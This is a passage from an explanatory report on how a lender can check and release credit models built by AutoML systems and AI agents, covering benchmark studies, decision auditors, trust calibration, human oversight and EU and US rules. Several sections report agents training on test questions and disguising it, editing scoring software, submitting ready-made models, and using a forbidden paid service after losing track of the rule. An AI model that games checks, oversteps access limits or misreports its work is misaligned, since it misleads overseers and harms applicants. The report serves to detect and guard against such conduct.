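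Results varied widely between runs. On the function-calling test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Scores of about 1.5%, 1.5% and 89% would produce those figures, and the untrained models scored 1.5%. Some of the spread may come from penalties, because Rank and colleagues gave the untrained model's score to any run in which they caught the agent cheating. The weighted averages over all seven benchmarks were much steadier, typically varying by about 2 points, but a lender building a single model cannot rely on such an average.

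An agent's performance also depends on the software that runs its language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% overall in OpenAI's agent program and 7.7% in an open-source one, although the second figure comes from a single run. If a vendor changes either the language model or the program that runs it, the lender should retest the agent as if it were new.

The instructions banned training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring program and substituting another model. A language model then checked each run's code. It flagged 23 cases of training on test material by five of the most recently tested agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others copied questions into data they described as synthetic, or used a public dataset that contained test material. One agent renamed functions, which disguised the copying. Another agent submitted a ready-made model after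 several failed attempts at training.

An agent can also stop following a rule during a long run. About two and a half hours into one run, an agent noted that it must not use a paid OpenAI service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failures, it used the service for that purpose. It had the password because the scoring program needed it. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the text the agent could still see. The lender can reduce this risk by enforcing important limits through access controls, which don't depend on the agent remembering them.

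Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. Their results only weakly support this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The checker may also have flagged runs that broke no rules, because it was instructed to treat unclear overlaps with the test as violations.

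If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of seven, as 12 in 84 suggests, three runs in a row will all be clean about 63% of the time. A few clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean, and the lender has to check each run whose model it might release. The agents in both benchmarks predate the models released in autumn 2026, which could break rules more or less often.

### Scoring decisions as well as results

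A bad decision can produce a good score. For example, if an agent constructs a feature from the answers it is supposed to predict, its validation result improves, and anyone who looks only at results will see a success. In the same February 2026 paper that tested AutoGluon's robustness, Du and colleagues reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems to see whether they checked decisions separately from results. All 23 relied mainly on the final model's performance, and none gave individual decisions a quality score for people to review. Twenty had intermediate checks, but these only tested whether a step had passed or failed, measured its effect afterwards, or helped the agent choose what to try next.

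Du and colleagues propose a separate auditor that reads the log after a run. It rates each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk, and flags those that look dangerous. To test it, they took 125 decisions and planted faults in 75 of them, such as shuffling records that should have stayed in date order or choosing a large neural network for a tiny dataset. The auditor caught 68 of the 75 faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions. Most of the seven faults it missed were subtle and left little trace in the log.

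In this test, 93% of the flags were correct (68 of 73). That figure depends on the share of faulty decisions, which was 60% here and would presumably be much lower in an ordinary run. The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of decisions that are faulty, $r$ is the share of faults the auditor catches (68/75, or 91%) and $f$ is the share of sound decisions it wrongly flags (5/50, or 10%). Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 5% are faulty. The auditor catches about 45 of the 50 faults and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound decisions. Only about one flag in three is correct.

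Even that estimate is rough, because the test included only 50 sound decisions. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3%, which would make about three in five flags correct, to 22%, which would make about one in five correct. The auditor could still save the lender's reviewer a lot of work. In the example, the reviewer would read about 140 decisions instead of 1,000, and the 860 unread ones would contain about five faults.

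A bigger reservation is that these tests didn't use a language model. Du and colleagues simulated one with fixed rules and random noise. When they repeated the experiment 500 times with different noise, only 14.4% of the repetitions did as well as the published result. The work shows how such an auditor could be organised, but not how well one using a language model would perform on a real agent's messy log.

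### What written reasons can show

Du and colleagues also tested the auditor on 60 short samples of an agent's reasoning. Twelve were sound, and the other 48 contained invented facts, contradictions, wrong numbers or reasons that didn't match the action taken. The auditor judged 45 of the 60 correctly, or 75%. If the score counted only whether a sample was sound or flawed, an auditor that rejected every sample would have done better, with 80%.

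The results also differed by type of error. The auditor caught 11 of the 12 contradictions, which it could find in the text alone, but only 6 of the 12 mismatches between reasons and actions. Those mismatches would mislead a reviewer most, because the stated reason can be clear and sensible but false. For example, an agent might write that it kept the validation loans separate when its code used them to fill in missing incomes.

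An agent may sometimes leave no written reasoning to check. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models can increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning. A lender should therefore design checks that work even if the agent writes down no reasoning.

One way to do this is to change a decision and see how the result changes. Du and colleagues considered 45 alternatives to decisions in five projects and estimated that they would change the final result by between −4.9% and +8.3%. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 1.6%. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the features and then data preparation. These effects were also simulated, but the lender can measure real ones by replacing a step, instead of only deleting it, and retraining the model. If the original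 model classifies 910 of 1,000 validation loans correctly, a change of 1.6% is about 15 loans. That could be luck, so the lender should repeat the comparison on several splits before concluding that the agent chose badly.

### A checking procedure

The lender should start with the hidden test loans, because this check doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. The agent must not have access to these loans, and they must come from customers who don't appear in its data, or a shortcut like the one in BaitBench will work on them too. Suppose the agent reports 90 errors on 1,000 validation loans. If the model makes 100 errors on the 1,000 hidden loans, chance could easily explain the difference. If it makes 200, something is wrong with the model, the data or the agent's report.

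Blind tests are practical in demanding fields. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications using Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Abulawi and colleagues, 2025), agents built models that predict when cooling breaks down at the surface of nuclear fuel. The study used an international benchmark that requires a separate blind test set, and the agents' model was about as accurate as one built by experts. The lender should keep the hidden score from the agent so that the test is used only once.

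Next, the lender should recompute every score that matters. It can use the model it retrains to check the record, as long as it scores that model with its own copy of the scoring code. Rank and colleagues found in early trials that an agent had edited the scoring software to raise its result. Retraining would also expose an agent that had submitted someone else's model.

The scoring code needs to measure enough to rule out an obvious shortcut. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face (Ghosh, 2026), gives an example. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026), the task was to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene and report a ratio that reveals defects. A script that read off the height of each peak without fitting any curves got the expected ratio in all eight cases. It would have earned full marks if the scoring program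 had checked only the ratio, so the program also checks the fitted curves. Similarly, the lender could score the model overall and separately for new customers, returning customers and the self-employed.

The reviewer should then compare the agent's report with its code. In 409 of the 681 runs that both BaitBench judges marked as hacking, at least one judge considered the shortcut visible in the submitted program. The lines the judges cited made up a median of only 8.7% of the program, so the reviewer needs to know what to look for. The reviewer can start with any code that uses customer numbers, searches for similar records or opens a file. It also helps to search the agent's notes and code comments for words such as "duplicate", "leak" and "test", because some of the agents that Rank and colleagues caught had described the violation in a comment.

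Reading the final code is not enough to detect shortcuts. In the coin-flip task, none of the 41 runs that both judges marked had a shortcut visible in the final program. The evidence was in the history of the run, such as repeated attempts to raise the public score. The reviewer should therefore check the log for how many times the agent looked at the validation loans, and check how it chose the winning model.

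The last check is for a person to review the steps that an automated auditor flags. Successful runs need this review as much as failed ones. According to its *leaderboard integrity update*, Terminal-Bench, a public test of agents, now requires a full log of every passing attempt and gives a score of zero if the agent exploited a loophole, most often by finding the solution online. Logs also show why a run failed. In the Hugging Face example, one language model failed 13 times, but it fitted the curves wrongly in only two of those cases. In the other 11 it produced no results file, which needs a different fix.

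This check has the weakest evidence behind it. The steps the BaitBench judges cited covered a median of 31% of the agent's log, so a reviewer might have a lot to read even with good flags. Prasad and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't measure how likely a person is to notice the problem. With two false alarms for every real fault, a reviewer may also start to dismiss flags without reading them carefully.

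Reading a random sample of unflagged decisions would rarely reveal what the auditor missed. If 860 unflagged decisions contain five faults, a sample of 50 will most likely contain none. The lender will learn more by taking the planted-error test that Wong suggests for reviewers and applying it to the reviewer and auditor together. If they find only six of ten planted faults, the lender should assume that they miss real faults too, and rely more on the hidden test loans when deciding whether to accept an agent's model.

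## Deciding how much to trust the system

Once the checks are finished, the executive has to decide how far the lender should rely on the model. Approving a bad model harms applicants and loses money, but if the executive rejects a good one, the lender keeps making errors the model would have avoided.

### Trust that matches capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automated equipment. In one case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

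Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two can differ, for example when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also defines over-reliance as behaviour, and notes that reliance doesn't rise linearly with trust. The lender should therefore watch what its staff do with the model's recommendations as well as asking how much they trust them.

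Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. Suppose three models have error rates of 8%, 12% and 20%, and the risk committee rates its trust in them at 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 out of 5. The order is right, but the ratings are so close that the committee would probably treat all three models alike. Trust should also be specific. The committee might have good reason to trust a model with salaried applicants but not with the self-employed, or in an ordinary year but not in a recession.

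Experience with a system doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. According to Lee and See, people judge automation largely by its worst behaviour, and a poor start lowers their trust even after the system improves. A small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, which is often reasonable, since people can work around a fault they know about. Appearance also affects trust, which is harder to justify. Cool colours and balanced layouts made people trust websites more, and pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

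### Trust for the right reason

A credit manager who approves a good model because its charts look polished would also approve a bad model with the same charts. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call such trust unwarranted in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would reduce the trust.

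Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust a model to do something in particular, which the researchers call a contract. A lender can test the contract "This model will refuse at most 50 of 900 good borrowers", but "This is a good model" is too vague to be a contract. A model can also be trustworthy for one purpose and not another. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that does no better than chance overall but is more accurate for some groups. People who know which groups those are can rely on the model when scoring their members.

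Warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or from its behaviour. Trust based on reasoning requires someone who knows what good reasoning would look like, so even a small decision tree may not give a layperson this kind of trust. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on behaviour as "trust in the evaluation scheme". An executive who relies on the hidden test result is trusting that those 1,000 loans resemble future applications and that nobody has misused them.

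Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring trust, changing the real quality of the model and measuring trust again. The lender could prepare eight reports in the same format, four on sound models and four on models a data scientist has deliberately spoiled, perhaps by leaving in the column of reminder letters. The reviewer then approves or rejects each model. A reviewer who approves everything gets four right, and one who tosses a coin gets at least seven right only about 3.5% of the time. Technical staff should take this test too, because Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models.

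### An early experiment on trust in AutoML

Few user studies have applied such a test. The 2020 experiments by Drozdal and colleagues, for example, did not. First, four graduate students each spent 30 minutes with each of four commercial AutoML products. All four said they didn't understand what the tools were doing. From their comments, Drozdal and colleagues identified two things to add: charts of the input data and a diagram of how the system constructs features.

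Twenty other students, all with some experience of machine learning, took part in the main experiment. They read screenshots from IBM's AutoAI describing four candidate models for approving loans, but didn't run an AutoML system themselves. Each student saw two packets in random order. The basic packet included accuracy measures, tables of errors and a chart of the most important features. The enriched packet added the data charts for ten students and the diagram for the other ten.

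| Measure | Basic packet | Enriched packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

With only the basic packet, 17 students would have deployed nothing. Of those who saw the data charts, 7 out of 10 would have deployed a model, compared with 9 out of 10 of those who saw the diagram. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much.

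The experiment shows that the added information increased trust, but not that it improved anyone's judgement, because nobody established whether any of the models was fit for use. Either the basic packet led 17 students to reject a usable model, or the enriched packet led 16 to approve a bad one.

Some of the increase may have been justified. A student who looks through the data charts and finds nothing odd has learned something relevant. The diagram is weaker evidence, since a system can construct features sensibly and still produce a model that fails on new applicants. Drozdal and colleagues could have distinguished justified from unjustified increases by including a packet about a deliberately bad model.

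The students also had nothing at risk, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where there is risk, so asking people about a hypothetical deployment may not measure trust at all. Everyone saw both kinds of packet, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Drozdal and colleagues warn that professionals may need different information than students do, and that first impressions may differ from trust built over time.

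The same 20 students then sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how important it was to their trust. These are some of the average rankings.

| Rank | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation metrics |
| 2 | Charts of model performance |
| 3 | How the system prepared the raw data |
| 4 | What each column means |
| 20 | Which types of model the system considered |
| 24 | How the data was split |
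| 25 | How the system constructed features |
| 27 | How the system searched for hyperparameters |

The students ranked the score near the top and the information they would need to judge it near the bottom, even though inflated scores come from bad splits and long searches. They were right to rank the meaning of columns highly, since knowing it can expose a column that gives away the outcome. The card about constructing features came 25th, yet nine of the ten students who saw a diagram of that process were willing to deploy a model. Asking people what information they need may therefore be a poor way to learn what changes their decisions.

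The students also disagreed in ways that the averages don't show. Six said that information about the raw data was most important to them, while two did not want to see it. Two others said that the hyperparameter search would matter more if they were doing research instead of approving loans.

### When practitioners accept or reject AutoML

People who use AutoML at work have more at stake. For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 of them, including one who worked on credit scoring. They rated their tools about 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use and 2.8 for transparency, averaged across the types of tool. Many used AutoML to build quick prototypes or to check models they had built by hand. Six switched back to manual work for critical projects.

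Some of their reasons concerned the evidence for the model. One user's tool reported 94% accuracy, but the user got much lower accuracy when running the model elsewhere and eventually gave up on AutoML. Another said that their tool detected leakage only when a column's correlation with the answer was about 99.99%. Such a tool would miss the leakage from the lender's reminder letters, because some borrowers repay after getting one.

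Other reasons concerned the user's own experience. One interviewee gave their tool the highest possible rating for visibility but still distrusted it. They could inspect every run but couldn't understand the designs the search produced, and they had seen good performance on only one run. They also felt unable to sign off on a model without hands-on experience of building it. Xin and colleagues conclude that people need control over the process, as well as transparency, before they can trust the result.

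That conclusion is only partly convincing. Doubting a result from a single run is sensible, and more runs would show whether the result holds. But building a model by hand can also make someone too confident in it, and a handmade model can have the same leak. Another interviewee said that AutoML had found models they would never have tried, and that these did better than their usual choices. The lender should apply the same tests to both kinds of model.

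In the interviews by Sun and colleagues, the stakes often determined whether people used AutoML. One user let new models go live automatically if their results passed a threshold. A healthcare information service was satisfied with about 80% accuracy from its chatbots. Other interviewees wanted people to keep control of medical diagnosis, partly because they saw no way to hold AutoML accountable for a mistake. This lack of accountability is a good reason to make a named person responsible for the model, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at diagnosis than people are.

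Zöller and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists acknowledged that AutoML produced good solutions but refused to use them, because they didn't want to be accountable for models they didn't understand. Some of those refusals may have been disuse, which means not using automation when it would help.

People with less expertise may be too trusting. Sun and colleagues found that such people were less likely to devise their own checks, and an engineer told Xin and colleagues that AutoML seems "like magic" to people outside the field. Those people often depend on charts that someone else has prepared. A software engineer in finance told Sun and colleagues that charts for outside audiences had to look professional and contain little text. Such charts are easier to read, but they may also raise trust regardless of the model's quality.

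Both interview studies recruited at least about half of their participants through personal contacts, and neither checked whether people had accepted good models and rejected bad ones. The studies are more useful for showing what reasons people give than for estimating how common those reasons are.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence against it. It can lead to over-reliance, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI predictions. Explanations meant to help people spot those predictions sometimes make them harder to spot. The same paper cites an experiment in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites research on software that advises doctors, in which fuller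 explanations could both increase trust and produce over-reliance.

An explanation can make a mistake more persuasive because it supplies reasons for the wrong answer. Suppose the lender's model recommends a loan and lists low debt as the main reason, but the applicant left the debt field blank and the system filled it with the median. The explanation correctly describes what the model did, but an underwriter who reads it may see no need to check the form.

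The overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by $g$ percentage points when the model is right and lower it by $l$ points when it is wrong. The average change is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

If $g$ is 3 and $l$ is 12, explanations raise accuracy by 1.5 points when the model is wrong about 10% of cases. They lower accuracy once it is wrong about more than 20%, and at 50% the loss is 4.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why an explanation that helps with ordinary applications could hurt with the difficult ones that a lender sends for review.

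In defence of explanation, Khuat and colleagues argue that reluctance to use results nobody can explain is "completely warranted" when the stakes are high, as in medical diagnosis and financial investment. An explanation can also reveal faults that a test set cannot. If the test loans include the reminder letters, the model will score well, but the letters will appear near the top of a list of its most important features. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should also make people distrust a model that doesn't deserve their trust.

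The design of the explanation may settle part of this dispute. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning work with coding agents, cites evidence that over-reliance can fall when engaging with the system takes less effort. A note that the debt figure was missing, with a link to the form, would probably help the underwriter more than a longer account of the model's reasoning. The lender can test this by giving underwriters applications with known mistakes and comparing how many they catch with each kind of explanation and with none.

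### Supervising an agent

When an agent builds a model, people have more to check but also more reasons to skip checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. The lender can't safely rely on either shortcut, because an agent can depart from its plan and a program can pass every unit test while using a leaked column.

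The agent may also have written the tests. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) argues that accepting an agent's test results or summaries as assurance without challenging them enough is over-reliance. The paper offers a framework and no measurements, but its argument applies directly to a lender whose agent both builds the model and reports its score.

Careful checking takes time. *Waypoint* cites a study in which people spent 22.4% of their session verifying the output of a code-generation tool, and other work in which reviewing agent-written code could take more interaction than reviewing code by people. It also cites evidence that the plans people prefer don't reliably help them do the task. The lender should therefore count review as part of the work of using an agent, and shouldn't choose between an agent's proposals by how sensible they sound.

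Reviewers also need to see more than the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people guided a coding agent but could see only the output of its code. The agent never completed a full task. Different faults in a program can produce the same output, so people couldn't tell which one to fix. A reviewer who sees only "200 errors on 1,000 loans" has the same problem and needs the code, the log and the data to find the cause.

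The lender also cannot count on staff to lose trust after bad results. The same survey cites a large behavioural study in which people who treated an AI as an authority on predictions restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even when the predictions failed. However, Lee and See found that failures often damage trust, so the reaction probably depends on the system and how people see it.

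This evidence comes mainly from programming and people using general AI systems, so supervisors of model-building agents may behave differently. Supervisors like the lender have one advantage over many programmers because they can compare the model's predictions with hidden outcomes.

### A release decision for the lender

The executive should start by comparing the model with what the lender would use instead. Suppose the lender's current credit rules misclassify 230 of the 1,000 hidden test loans and the new model misclassifies 200. Both get the same 170 loans wrong, so the rules alone misclassify another 60 and the model alone another 30. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Rejecting the model because it feels unfamiliar would mean about 30 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

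That estimate covers only people like those who received loans in the past. The lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has little evidence of how accurate the model is for similar people. It should trust the model less for these applicants, for instance by sending an application to an underwriter if the current rules would refuse it and the model would approve it.

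The table suggests how the executive could use the main findings. The risk committee should set the exact limits before anyone sees the results.

| Evidence | Supports use | Supports limited use with review | Supports refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test loans | The model meets every limit with a margin for chance | It meets the limits overall, but some groups are too small to judge | It misses a limit or does far worse than in validation |
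| Comparison with current rules | Clearly better | Too close to call | Clearly worse |
| Leakage review | Every input is available when someone applies | A few related borrowers were on both sides of the split, and removing them barely changes the score | The model needs information that the lender gets only later |
| Repeated runs | Few applicants get a different decision | Underwriters can handle the disputed cases | There are too many disputed cases to review |
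| Record of the run | An outsider can retrain the model | Small differences remain, within the agreed limit | Nobody can reproduce the model or explain why |
| Reviewer | Finds most planted faults | Misses some, but other checks cover the same faults | Nobody competent has the authority to refuse |

A lender should trust the system only as far as its worst finding allows. High accuracy can't make up for a leaked column, because the leak may have caused the accuracy. Trust ratings and polished charts should carry no weight. When staff object, the lender should investigate if they identify a possible fault. For example, it can test an underwriter's claim that the model seems too generous to seasonal workers. General discomfort with automation is no reason to refuse the system.

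"Limited use with review" is worthwhile only if the review catches mistakes. The two equally accurate models in the earlier example disagreed about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the winner was wrong about 50 of those. Suppose an underwriter sees the winner's recommendation for each of the 100 and accepts 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 40 of the 50 right ones. The over-reliance rate is 70%, and the rate of rejecting good advice is 20%. The underwriter makes 45 errors, only five fewer than the model alone.

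If an underwriter makes 45 errors after seeing the model's recommendation but would make 30 without it, showing the recommendation adds 15 errors. The lender could then ask for the underwriter's decision before showing the recommendation. It should measure error rates with and without the recommendation on past loans before relying on the review, and measure them again later in case people become less careful. The law may require human oversight, but a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection.

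The lender can also limit how many people the model affects at first. One of Xin and colleagues' interviewees released models in stages under human supervision because the models directly affected users. The lender could begin by recording the model's recommendations without acting on them, then use it for small loans. Jacovi and colleagues consider data from real use the most realistic evidence of how a model behaves, though conditions can still change. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, so a few weeks without any would be weak evidence that the model works.

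New evidence should be able to change the decision in either direction. The lender can reconsider a refused model after removing the leak, retraining the model and testing it on fresh loans. It can extend limited use to the self-employed once it has enough outcomes to judge the model separately on that group. If the lender introduces a new type of loan or a recession begins, the model is operating in conditions it wasn't tested in, and the executive should restore the review until there are results from those conditions.

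## Meeting legal requirements at release and at retraining

Releasing the model gives the lender legal duties, and changing it later can trigger some of them again. Suppose the lender operates in both the European Union and the United States. The EU has a detailed law on credit models, but most of it doesn't apply until December 2027. US banking agencies have published principles that apply now, but banks don't have to follow them.

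### The EU's rules for a credit model

The European Commission's guide *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The law itself, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts more duties on a system's provider than on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A lender that builds its own model with AutoML is both provider and deployer. It assesses its own compliance before release, because the law doesn't require an outside body to approve credit models.

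Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, how the provider cleaned the data, which outside tools it used, and signed and dated test reports. The log of an AutoML run contains many of these facts but few of the reasons. For example, it can show that the software picked the pipeline from trial 88 because it made the fewest errors, but not why the lender thought counting errors was the right way to choose.

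Annex IV makes no exception for choices made by software. A sensible reading is that the lender should justify the rules of the search (the metric, the search space and the data split) and then show what the winning model's main components contribute. If an agent built the model, the lender should write this part of the documentation itself, because an agent's stated reasons may not match what it did. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

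Article 12 requires the released system to record events automatically while it is in use, so that the lender can spot risks and notice substantial changes. This log is separate from the record of the 200 trials. For each application, the lender might store the inputs, the model version, the score and whether an underwriter overruled it. The Act requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months. A lender needs them for longer, because defaults can take a year or more to appear and the lender has to match each one to the score that preceded it.

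Under Article 13, deployers must receive instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A lender that uses its own model would write these for its own underwriters. If its tests included too few self-employed borrowers to judge how well the model performs for them, the lender should state this in the instructions.

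Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions support good oversight but don't guarantee it. An underwriter could meet all of Article 26's criteria and still accept 35 of 50 wrong recommendations, so the lender should measure how many errors its reviewers catch as well as record their training.

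Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and consistent throughout the system's life, but the Act sets no minimum. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults, so the lender's tests with missing incomes are useful as legal evidence. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system later learns from.

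Article 25 determines who the provider is when several companies are involved. The lender becomes the provider if it buys a finished scoring system and substantially modifies it, or if it uses a general prediction system for credit. Since a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A vendor could put this restriction in its standard terms, so the lender should check for it before buying.

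A company that supplies only a tool or component must agree in writing with the provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. It is debatable whether this duty covers software that builds a model but is not part of it, though the Act's preamble mentions tools for training and testing models. Free, open-source tools such as AutoGluon are exempt, but open-source general-purpose AI models are not. The amendment made both of these supply-chain duties subject to fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

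The amendment also helps with fairness testing. To measure the approval gap between ethnic groups, the lender needs data on ethnicity, which EU law otherwise restricts heavily. The new Article 4a lets providers use such data under strict security to detect and correct bias when no other data would work, but they must delete it afterwards. Lenders will have to plan for that deletion because they need to measure the gap again at every retraining.

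### The sixteen-month delay

The duties for credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing the wording of Articles 12 to 15 or Article 26.

The European Union defends the delay by citing the late arrival of national authorities and of the technical standards meant to explain how companies could comply. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by that October. A lender trying to comply in August 2026 would therefore have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy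 meant.

Critics disagree about whether the amendment loosens the Act too little or too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because companies will face much the same burden later. ALFIE, a research project that develops AutoML tools, reports in *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society organisations see the amendment as a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights.

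The defence explains why some delay was necessary, but it is less convincing given the preamble's promise not to reduce protection. A duty that begins in December 2027 does not help an applicant whom an undocumented model refuses earlier that year. Refused applicants do have other rights. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily, which gives applicants rights to information and human review.

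The delay also affects when lenders will want to change their models. Under the amended Article 111, a system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act doesn't define a significant change of design. Retraining the same pipeline on newer loans probably isn't one, while a new search that selects different features and a different algorithm probably is. A lender could therefore avoid the rules by keeping a model long after it should have been replaced. It would be wiser to write the documentation at release, while the people who made the choices can still explain them.

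### The principles for US banks

In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped how banks check their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. That includes models that predict default, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

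The central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The lender's independent reviewer fits this description if the reviewer can use the veto in practice.

Reviewers first examine conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and testing during development. The agencies accept that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than reviewing the theory. This suits AutoML, because reviewers cannot derive a 200-tree ensemble from economic theory, but they can compare it with a readable model and check which features it relies on.

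Outcomes analysis, such as the lender's calibration check, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues these checks after release to find out whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, the agencies suggest controls such as limits on how it uses the model.

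Banks often can't see the code or data behind a vendor's model, but the same principles apply. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it and track its results. For an AutoML platform, that means validating each model the platform produces rather than relying on the vendor's benchmark results.

All of this is advice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. Agencies may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, so a mid-sized lender may fall outside its main audience. Such a lender must still comply with laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles refused applicants to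 the reasons for the decision, whether a person or an automated system built the model.

### An ordinary model with an agent for a builder

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. Suppose an agent writes the code for an ensemble of decision trees, which a lender then freezes and uses to score applicants. SR 26-2 appears to cover the ensemble, since it generates no text and takes no actions, but not the agent that built it.

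The agencies haven't confirmed this interpretation of the text. Its practical effect is smaller than it first seems, because reviewing the model's conceptual soundness means reviewing the choice of data, the assumptions and the development tests. The agent made those choices, so the reviewer has to examine much of its work anyway. The guidance offers no principles for the agent's other conduct, such as which files it may open or whether it can access the test loans, or for what happens when its supplier replaces the language model. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these through their own risk management.

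The model can be treated separately from its builder only while the two stay apart. If the released pipeline uses a language model to summarise each applicant's bank statements, it contains generative AI, and it is unclear how far the guidance applies. If the agent stays on after release to monitor, retrain and replace the model, the whole system looks agentic. A lender that wants the clearer rules should release a fixed model that runs without the agent.

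Most commentary took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article argues instead that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise thinks examiners already have tools they can use.

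One agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since addressed agents directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, who supervise national banks. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for all AI. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while the April principles apply to other models. On that reading, an examiner could use the April principles for the ensemble and the November framework for the agent.

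The framework grades a system by the consequences of failure, how much power people have given it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. An agent that proposes loan models for people to review would therefore rank below one that can release a model itself. The framework sets no enforceable standards either, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

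In April the agencies also promised to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have done so by early December. In September they asked for comment on proposed guidance for managing third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November they extended the comment period. That proposal could affect lenders that buy AutoML from a vendor.

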